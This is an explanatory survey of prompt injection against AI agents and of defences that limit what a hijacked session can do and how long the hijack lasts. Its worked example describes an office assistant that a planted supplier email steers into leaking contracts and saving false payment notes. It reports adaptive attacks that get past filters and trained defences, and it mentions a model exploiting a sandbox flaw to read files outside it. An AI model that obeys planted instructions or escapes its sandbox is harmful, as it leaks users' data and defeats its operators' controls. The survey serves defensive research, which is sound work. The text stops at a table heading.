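# Limiting the reach and lifetime of compromised AI agent sessions as a defence against prompt injection

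## Prompt injection and what a compromised execution context is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to September 2022, when the developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Early attacks mostly made chatbots give answers their makers had not intended. The potential harm grew once developers connected models to mailboxes, files and payment systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model has such tools, a wrong response can become an action in the outside world.

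Defences take two broad approaches. Input filtering inspects text before the model acts on it and blocks or cleans whatever looks like an injection. Containment limits what a compromised session can do or how long it lasts, on the assumption that some injections will get past any filter. A session is one run with its own conversation history, which the software discards when the run ends. How these systems run determines what has to be contained.

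### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop for agents in general. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or fetching a page. The software, not the model, carries out the call, then appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool call.

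In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI does this for speed, because the provider can then reuse earlier computation. As a result, text that a tool returned at the third step is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and when the user writes again, the new prompt includes that history too. When a conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text a model can see when it produces its next output), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may or may not include a planted instruction.

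An AI office assistant at a small manufacturing firm might be able to read emails from suppliers, open the firm's private files, send mail from an employee's account, and save notes for later sessions. The employee asks it to summarise the week's supplier emails and list any price changes. The model requests the emails, and the software fetches forty messages from outside the firm and puts them in the same prompt as the employee's request.

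### Why the model cannot simply tell data from instructions

Parameterised queries solved the database version of this problem by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret a customer's input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

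Developers tag text to show whether it comes from the system's operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to take information from tool results without obeying them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that marked everything as user text, so the style of the passages affected the scores more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak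 data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but in a separate test the researchers reworded planted text to remove its telltale style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Some researchers have tried to build the separation into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of every data token by 90 degrees, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer onward. This lowered attack success on both direct and indirect injection benchmarks without any safety training. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear what counts as data. But Wang and colleagues stress that many real tasks require an agent to take direction from what it finds, such as a configuration file or a condition it has to check first. If the employee tells the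 assistant to do whatever a supplier's onboarding checklist requires, the checklist is both data and instructions, and no labelling scheme can separate the two.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's message. Usually the attacker is the user, trying to make a chatbot ignore its standing instructions. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the agent fetches while it works. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

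Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, among other systems. They also foresaw email attacks on assistants that read email, and injections that copy themselves into an assistant's memory. Brodt and colleagues say that indirect injection turns the user from attacker into victim, and that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. Indirect injection is the form that matters most for agents, because much of their work is reading other people's text.

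The user can be the victim of a direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message. Microsoft (2026) found companies placing "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the reader's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request for a summary and another for the assistant to remember the company favourably. A defence that treats only fetched content as untrusted would miss this injection.

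### The four parts of an execution context

An agent's execution context is everything that affects what it does or can do while it runs. It has four parts: the context window, the machine on which the tools run, the credentials the agent acts with, and the persistent state it loads, meaning memories, files, databases and other records that outlast a session. These parts fail in different ways. For example, Microsoft listed exposed credentials and altered memory as separate risks when it warned companies about OpenClaw, an agent runtime that users host themselves.

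An execution context counts as compromised once attacker-written instructions can influence what the agent does, even if the attack does not succeed. Brodt and colleagues treat injection as a foothold in the context window that does not by itself guarantee a successful attack, because the model may still refuse to follow the instructions.

**Context window.** Suppose one of the forty supplier emails contains a passage that an attacker wrote for the assistant. The context window is compromised as soon as the software appends that email to the prompt, though nothing else is compromised yet. The model may summarise the passage like the rest of the email. But the passage stays in the window and could still take effect later in the session, for example when the employee asks the assistant to draft replies.

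**Machine.** If the model follows the passage, it requests a tool call that the employee never wanted, perhaps to open the folder of contracts. The request looks like any other, so the software opens the folder. From then on, the attacker's instructions influence what the machine opens, runs or changes. The office assistant can open private files, and a coding agent with a command line could run any program on the computer. It can also be hard to tell what counts as part of the machine. Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to its built-in command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

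The assistant sends the contracts to the attacker by email from the employee's account. The attacker never sees the account's password or access token and does not need to, because the assistant uses it on the attacker's behalf. Stealing a credential is a different kind of compromise. If the assistant had found a password in one of the files and emailed it to the attacker, the attacker could log in directly and would no longer need the assistant.

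**Persistent state.** Finally the assistant saves a note with false payment details for a supplier. The employee closes the session and the software drops the conversation, the attacker's email included. The note remains. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, give a compact way to write down what has happened. (They use "execution context" for the model-visible text alone.) At any step, what the model sees is

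$$C = \mathcal{A}(I, H, p, q)$$

where $I$ is the developer's instructions, $H$ the session's history, $q$ the current input, $p$ whatever the system has loaded from its stored state $P$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the procedure that puts these together. Ending the session empties $H$. It does nothing to $P$. The false note sits in $P$ from the moment the assistant writes it, and acts only if some later session loads it as part of $p$.

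An attack doesn't have to involve all four parts or follow this order. For example, if an injection contains only an instruction to remember something, the assistant copies it from the context window to its notes without opening any private files.

### Reach and lifetime

Reach is the set of actions and data available to a compromised session. For the office assistant, it includes every file it can open, every address it can write to and every note it can save. David C suggests a blunt way to estimate the damage, which is to imagine that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst outcome would be.

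Lifetime is how long a compromised part of the execution context stays in use, measured in time or in agent decisions. Decisions are often the better unit because an agent can make a great many in a few minutes. Each part has its own lifetime. The planted passage lasts until the session ends or the software discards it, a tampered machine until someone rebuilds it, a stolen credential until it expires or its owner revokes it, and a false note until someone deletes it.

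Limiting either the reach or the lifetime of a compromise does not necessarily limit the other. If the firm starts a fresh session for every email, the planted passage lasts perhaps a minute, which is still plenty of time for the agent to open the contracts and email them out. If the firm instead removes the tools for opening files and sending email but leaves the notes, the agent can no longer email the contracts, but the false payment details may stay in the notes for months.

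Both patterns exist outside the example. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral examine a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial office assistant, that let an outsider extract private data with a single email. The attack could do its harm without leaving anything behind for a later session. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Willison blames such leaks on a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, all of which the invented assistant has.

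The "Summarize with AI" buttons are close to the reverse, because they can only bias later recommendations, but the bias lasts as long as the memory entry does. Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. The count is better evidence of intent than of damage, because these were attempts, and Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

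### How experiments measure attacks and defences

Most experiments report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks it completes. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

The most common test bed is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces with working tools. Its original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four suites, and pairs every task with every goal in the same suite to make 629 security cases. The Workspace suite, which includes email, calendar and cloud files, is the closest to the office assistant. Later papers often give a different total. For example, *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases for version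 1.2.1, and all the added cases are in Workspace.

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals (2024) | Security cases (2024) | Security cases (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

In each case the software places the injection in content that the agent will fetch during the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

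They define three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Usage has since loosened. *SecOPD* counts any success at the user's task under attack and notes that the measures can overlap, so an agent that summarises the emails and also leaks the contracts may count towards both utility under attack and attack success.

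An average attack success rate can hide large differences between goals. In the 2024 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal that required two unrelated actions never succeeded. The average also gives every goal equal weight, whether the attacker wants to pass on a link or empty a bank account. The rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, too. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a program that rewrites injections for a given agent and defence, using only whether each attempt worked. Against many defences that had looked strong, its injections succeeded more often than fixed ones, so a rate from a fixed list is best read as a lower bound.

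Even for a single model, the attack success rate varies with the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios and in 2.0% of cases on a more general test that allowed 15 attempts.

AgentDojo is of little use for testing limits on how long a compromise lasts. Debenedetti and colleagues say that it does not cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in a row without resetting its context, and Xie and colleagues observe that its attacks begin and end within one session. It can measure the effect of taking tools away from an agent, but not the effect of cleaning up the agent's notes before the next session.

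## Input filtering and the argument for containment

A filter is usually the easiest defence to add to an agent, because it leaves the model and its tools unchanged. In the office assistant, it would check each of the forty supplier emails before the software appends it to the prompt. Filters stop many attacks, but the case for containment depends on how they perform against attackers who know about them and can keep trying.

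### How filters work

A trained classifier is a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its developers collect harmless text and known injections, and train it to tell them apart. Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard all work this way. If the classifier flags an email, the software withholds it or returns a stock refusal.

Some detectors look for an injection's effect on a model. DataSentinel instructs a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the email being checked. If the model fails to repeat the word, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the email has redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

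A sanitiser deletes the suspicious passage and passes on the rest, so the assistant can still summarise a poisoned email. This is harder than classifying, because the sanitiser has to find where the injection starts and stops. Suppliers' emails also contain many legitimate instructions, such as a request to quote a new order number, and deleting everything instruction-like would remove those too. The narrowest sanitisers remove only fixed strings that have a special meaning to the model.

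Software can leave untrusted text in place but enclose it in delimiters, such as XML tags, and tell the model to treat whatever is inside as data. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, is a well-known version. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on that request. Both methods depend on the model treating the untrusted text as data, and the role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will.

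All of these defences use few resources. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found the text-level ones efficient, while those that control execution used up to three times the resources of an undefended agent. Filters also work well against attacks their developers have seen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against agents using spotlighting or sandwiching.

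### Training the model to resist

A developer can instead train the model to ignore instructions in data, so that no filter has to catch the injection. The model reads it and should carry on with the user's task.

StruQ, one of the best-known methods, reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), StruQ's developers take a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and train it on clean examples, in which it follows the user, and contaminated ones, in which it ignores a second instruction in the data section. A sanitiser strips the special tokens from incoming text so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. SecAlign goes further by training the model to prefer a good response over a bad one for each contaminated example. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy teaches a model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions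 above anything a tool returns.

StruQ's original results were already mixed. *StruQ* (2024) reports that the method stopped hand-written attacks. On a Llama model, it cut the success rate of TAP, an automated attack, from 97% to 9%, but it cut the success rate of GCG, which uses the model's internal gradients to search for effective text, only from 97% to 58%. The researchers attribute the optimised attacks' greater success to the way they fit the injection to the user's request, whereas hand-written attacks reuse the same text for every task. *SecAlign* (2024) reports cutting the success of optimised attacks by a further factor of more than four, which its developers took as a hint that secure models might be possible.

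### Results against adaptive attackers

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out that the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on a single attacker goal, making the model print a fixed phrase. They substituted varied goals drawn from ordinary language tasks and multiple-choice questions, and scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task.

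A version of GCG adapted to the defences scored 1.00 against StruQ on both benchmarks, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. StruQ's sanitiser did not prevent this because it did not delete the near-equivalents of special tokens that the attack used. The training also made the models worse at legitimate work. On the first benchmark, accuracy and similar measures averaged 0.65 for the original model, 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

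These GCG tests were small, with 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other. GCG also needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. But the researchers also tried a hand-written attack on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. The attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 without access to the weights.

Another problem, found by Jia and colleagues, is that a detector with a high AUC can still flag most clean text. The AUC is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a detector ranks contaminated text above clean text. Developers sometimes report it without the false negative rate (the share of injections missed) or the false positive rate (the share of clean text flagged). PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the first benchmark but flagged 89% of the clean samples. At that rate it would hold back about 36 of the forty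 supplier emails if all of them were harmless.

Attention Tracker, which looks for a shift in the model's attention from the user's instruction to something in the data, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks. But with its threshold fixed, as it must be in real use, it missed 69% of the injections on one of them. After the researchers optimised the injections to evade it, it missed 96% on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

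Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, 10 of which were for prompt injection. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive automated attack |
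|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret word | Every case |
| MELON | Two runs compared | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| StruQ | Trained model | Every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trained model | 96% |

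The other two defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and the attacks succeeded against both at least 96% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure.

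The test conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and in the tests on classifiers the attack program could see the classifier's confidence score after every try, which an outsider emailing a company's assistant could rarely do. But the attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked. The human participants also had limited information and feedback, yet in a selected subset of scenarios at least one of them succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

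The text that got past the classifiers often resembled a routine workplace procedure. A classifier can catch text like that only by also flagging more harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still beat the system when it combined several detectors. They nevertheless recommend detectors as one limited layer of defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Some commercial safeguards have done much better. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. This is strong evidence that safeguards can make adaptive attacks less successful. But the 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and the share of environments where at least one of the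 100 attempts succeeded could be much higher.

### How success grows with retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The security firm Gray Swan runs benchmarks that measure this chance. The table gives the attack success rate after different numbers of attempts. The first row comes from an older benchmark, so only the last three are directly comparable with each other.

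| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025 benchmark) | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026 benchmark) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026 benchmark) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026 benchmark) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures. They come from a general benchmark on which Gray Swan compared models from several developers, though they sometimes circulate as results for coding agents. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would grow to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred was 63.0%, so retrying helps an attacker a great deal, but far less than independence would predict. The gap suggests that almost no attack worked in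 some scenarios, while others took only a few attempts.

The figures for the three newer models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The improvement since Opus 4.5 is large and also appears on the older benchmark. hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate as 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero for a hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks after Fable 5.1's, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

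The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is not a reliable estimate of a determined attacker's chance of success, because none of the fifteen attempts was adapted to that model. Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks that contestants had developed against other models, choosing those that transferred well between models. The fifteen attempts are drawn from this collection. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse when contestants have targeted them specifically, and leaves such models out of the comparison for that reason.

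New attacks can also change an old model's score. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark and 4.8% on the current one. Between the two versions, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting, which probably explains most of the difference.

The Fable 5.1 result is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. In 23% of the runs, another safeguard had redirected the request to an older model, which proved about as resistant. At a 0.07% success rate, the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for fifteen, exactly as measured. Retries still increased the attacker's chances almost in proportion to the number of attempts, but from a much lower starting point.

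Attack success rates also vary between kinds of agent. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. The gap was wider in the results for Claude Opus 4.6 that the technology news site VentureBeat reported in February 2026. None of 200 attempts worked in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical environment, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

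Most of this progress is documented for one developer's models. On the 2026 benchmark, the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts among other companies' models was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents published by four developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew over repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

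### Positions on whether injection can be solved

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", a statement that The Decoder dates to December 2025. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statement and cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities. OWASP notes that a model used to screen for injections is itself vulnerable to them.

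David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, so he advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

The most optimistic view comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes him as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* gives a longer version of the remark, in which Cherny says that the success rate of attacks falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the trained model with two further layers. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier in Auto Mode blocks tool calls that look dangerous. This comes closest to defending filtering as the main layer, though Cherny credits the model's training and the check on its actions as much as the filter.

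The failure rates of two layers can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In that case, a probe that misses one injection in ten and a model that follows one in a hundred would together let through one in a thousand. Jia and colleagues found that the failures were not independent in their attack on Attention Tracker, where every injection that evaded the detector also took control of the model.

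Anthropic reasonably answers that its probes examine incoming text, while Auto Mode examines outgoing actions. Wording that makes an email look harmless won't necessarily make sending the firm's contracts to a stranger look harmless. But Auto Mode still relies on a classifier to judge what is dangerous, and classifiers make mistakes.

Microsoft combines the two approaches. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists hardened instructions, spotlighting and a classifier among Microsoft's measures. It also lists FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it, without relying on anyone to spot the injection.

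### The argument for containment

The argument has four premises:

1. Some injections will succeed.
2. Attackers can retry and adapt.
3. Limits enforced outside the model do not depend on recognising the injected text.
4. Such limits can be tight enough to matter and loose enough for useful work.

If all four hold, an agent needs containment even with a good filter in place.

#### Some injections will succeed

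This premise is true of every model with published results across several kinds of agent, although it is a weaker claim than it was in 2025. It requires only that the models people use now sometimes fail, not that injection is unsolvable in principle. Fable 5.1 failed five times on attacks written for other models.

A score of zero, such as Opus 5's in the browser tests, does not refute it either. If those 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to about 2.3% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence). Narisetty and colleagues argue more generally that a model without a reliable boundary between instructions and data cannot be guaranteed to refuse, which is compatible with a very low failure rate.

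#### Attackers can retry and adapt

The experiments show what happens when attackers adapt, but not how often real attackers can. Someone who emails the office assistant may never learn whether the attempt worked, but they can practise elsewhere. PromptGuard's parameters are public, so anyone can test text against a private copy as often as they like. An attacker can also usually open their own account with a commercial assistant.

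An attacker can easily retry against a popular product by sending one email to a thousand inboxes, to use Anthropic's example. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, a thousand independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. But identical emails to identical assistants are not independent attempts, so most emails would probably fail on every assistant, while an occasional one would work on almost all of them. The average number of successes is the same, but an email that works would compromise many more assistants at once.

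A low failure rate may be good enough for some agents. The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts times the success rate times the damage from one success. An agent that only summarises public web pages for one person, with no private data and no way to send anything, might encounter ten injections a year. At a 0.07% success rate, one would succeed about every 140 years, and the result would be a misleading summary. A filter and a well-trained model are probably enough for this agent, and strict containment would be hard to justify.

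The reply is much weaker for a provider with a million users. At the same rate, one injection sent to each user would succeed 700 times on average, and each success could be a serious leak if the agents can open private files and send email. The reply also fails for a firm that attackers have specifically targeted, since the published rates do not measure attacks tailored to the model and its safeguards. So the second premise holds where an agent is valuable enough to attack repeatedly, while elsewhere it may be true but not matter much.

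#### What the other two premises need

The third premise is close to true by definition for a simple limit. If the office assistant has no tool for sending email, no wording in a supplier's message can give it one. More flexible limits need proof. Narisetty and colleagues borrow three requirements from the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a component that checks every access against a policy. The monitor must check every action, be protected from tampering by attackers, and be small enough for people to verify.

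A containment system can still end up depending on recognising malicious text. If a language model writes the policy that limits the agent after reading untrusted text, an injection may influence that policy. If the software has to label text as trusted or untrusted, it can mislabel an attacker's message that a user pastes in.

The enforcement can also have ordinary bugs. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and it was not a prompt injection, but a hijacked agent could look for the same sort of flaw. To support the third premise, researchers would therefore have to attack the limits with full knowledge of how they work, as Nasr and colleagues did with filters, and few have done so.

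The fourth premise is an empirical claim about trade-offs. Supporting it would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the limits, and finding that the limits sharply reduce attack success with little loss of utility. The tasks would have to include some where the agent needs to act on what it reads, because a limit that cuts the agent off from untrusted text does not reduce utility on tasks that don't depend on that text.

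Wang and colleagues found that common benchmarks mostly omit such tasks, which makes defences that isolate the agent look better than they are. When they included these tasks, none of the eight defences they tested combined strong security with high utility and low delay, and some of the stricter ones refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work. The office assistant would face the same difficulty. A rule against sending any email after reading a supplier's message would protect the contracts, but would also prevent the assistant from replying to suppliers.

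## Limiting what a compromised session can do

In an agent, a reference monitor sits between the model's request for a tool call and the software that carries it out. The monitor is ordinary code that compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy, then runs the call or refuses it. Some monitors also check where the arguments came from. Even if an injection completely takes over the model, it can only request tool calls, and the monitor can still refuse them.

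The policy usually aims for least privilege, a principle from the 1970s under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. This is harder for agents than for most software because an agent's job changes with every request. The office assistant needs to send email when the employee asks it to answer a supplier, but not when the employee asks for a summary. A person or program therefore has to write a different policy for each task, without letting the attacker influence it.

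### Rules on each tool call

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a named colleague. The monitor applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it sends the model an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the session can continue after a blocked attack.

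A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. If the employee asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails, the rules might allow the agent only to read this week's emails. A hijacked agent could still try to email the contracts to a stranger, but the rules would not allow it.

Some tasks show what they need only along the way, so Progent lets the rule-writing model propose changes after it sees a tool result. An attacker may have written part of that result. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a solver (a program that settles questions of logic) checks whether the proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

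$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects all such changes. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every update that loosened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When they froze the initial rules, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. Allowing updates lowered it to 1.0% because many updates tighten the rules, for example by fixing a message's recipient once the agent has looked it up.

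Shi and colleagues leave two attacks out of their AgentDojo figures, both of which steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. They argue that someone who controls a hotel's listing could falsify it without any injection. That argument is fair, but the exclusion also removes two attacks that Progent was never designed to stop.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's steps in advance. A model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside content, and a special interpreter runs the program. When a step has to interpret untrusted text, such as finding the prices in an email, a separate model with no tools reads the text and returns a value. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and checks these tags before it passes a value to a tool.

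For the weekly summary, the program would fetch the emails, extract the price changes and list them. It has no step for opening the contracts or sending mail, and a planted passage cannot add one. The tags matter when the program includes a risky step. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. The address comes from text that an attacker may have written, so the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the employee to confirm it.

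Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

### Labels that spread with the data

FIDES doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a two-part label to each piece of data. The integrity part is $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set $R$ of people who may read the data. Anything the agent derives from two sources takes the stricter value of each part:

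$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad T < U$$

For example, a supplier's email might have the label ($U$, {employee, supplier}) and a contract the label ($T$, {employee, manager}). A text based on both would be untrusted, and only the employee could read it.

The monitor then allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the request and its arguments are trusted. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is in $R$.

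These rules are very restrictive for an ordinary agent. The model's next request could depend on anything in its context window, so the request takes the label of the whole window. One supplier email would make every later request untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables. Only the variable's name enters the context window, and the model can pass the variable to a tool without loading the email's body.

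Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. A separate model without tools reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also extracts the details into a second variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An injection can falsify the answer or the details, but it can't pass new instructions to the model that chooses the tools. The yes or no is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for answers that carry little information.

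Firms also have to choose how strictly to apply the rules. If only the sender and recipients of an email are permitted to read it, the confidentiality rule would stop the assistant from sending a summary to the employee's manager. A firm could instead require only that the decision to send and the recipient are trusted, and assume that the employee meant to share the information.

The table shows what each design would do if the employee had asked only for a summary and an injection called for something more.

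| Attacker's goal | Progent | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the contracts | Blocked, unless every task may use read-only tools | No such step in the plan | Allowed if reading counts as harmless, but the contracts keep their labels |
| Email the contracts to a stranger | Blocked | No such step in the plan | Blocked |
| Save a note with false payment details | Blocked, unless the rules allow notes | No such step in the plan | Blocked if saving counts as consequential |
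| Put a false price in the summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy enforced. The benchmark's code recorded three successes against FIDES, which they reclassified as failures after inspecting them by hand. Across the designs they tested, they did not count calls the monitor had blocked, messages the policy permitted, or attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The zero therefore means only that no attack broke the policy, and an attacker may still have achieved something the policy allowed.

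The protection reduced utility considerably. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

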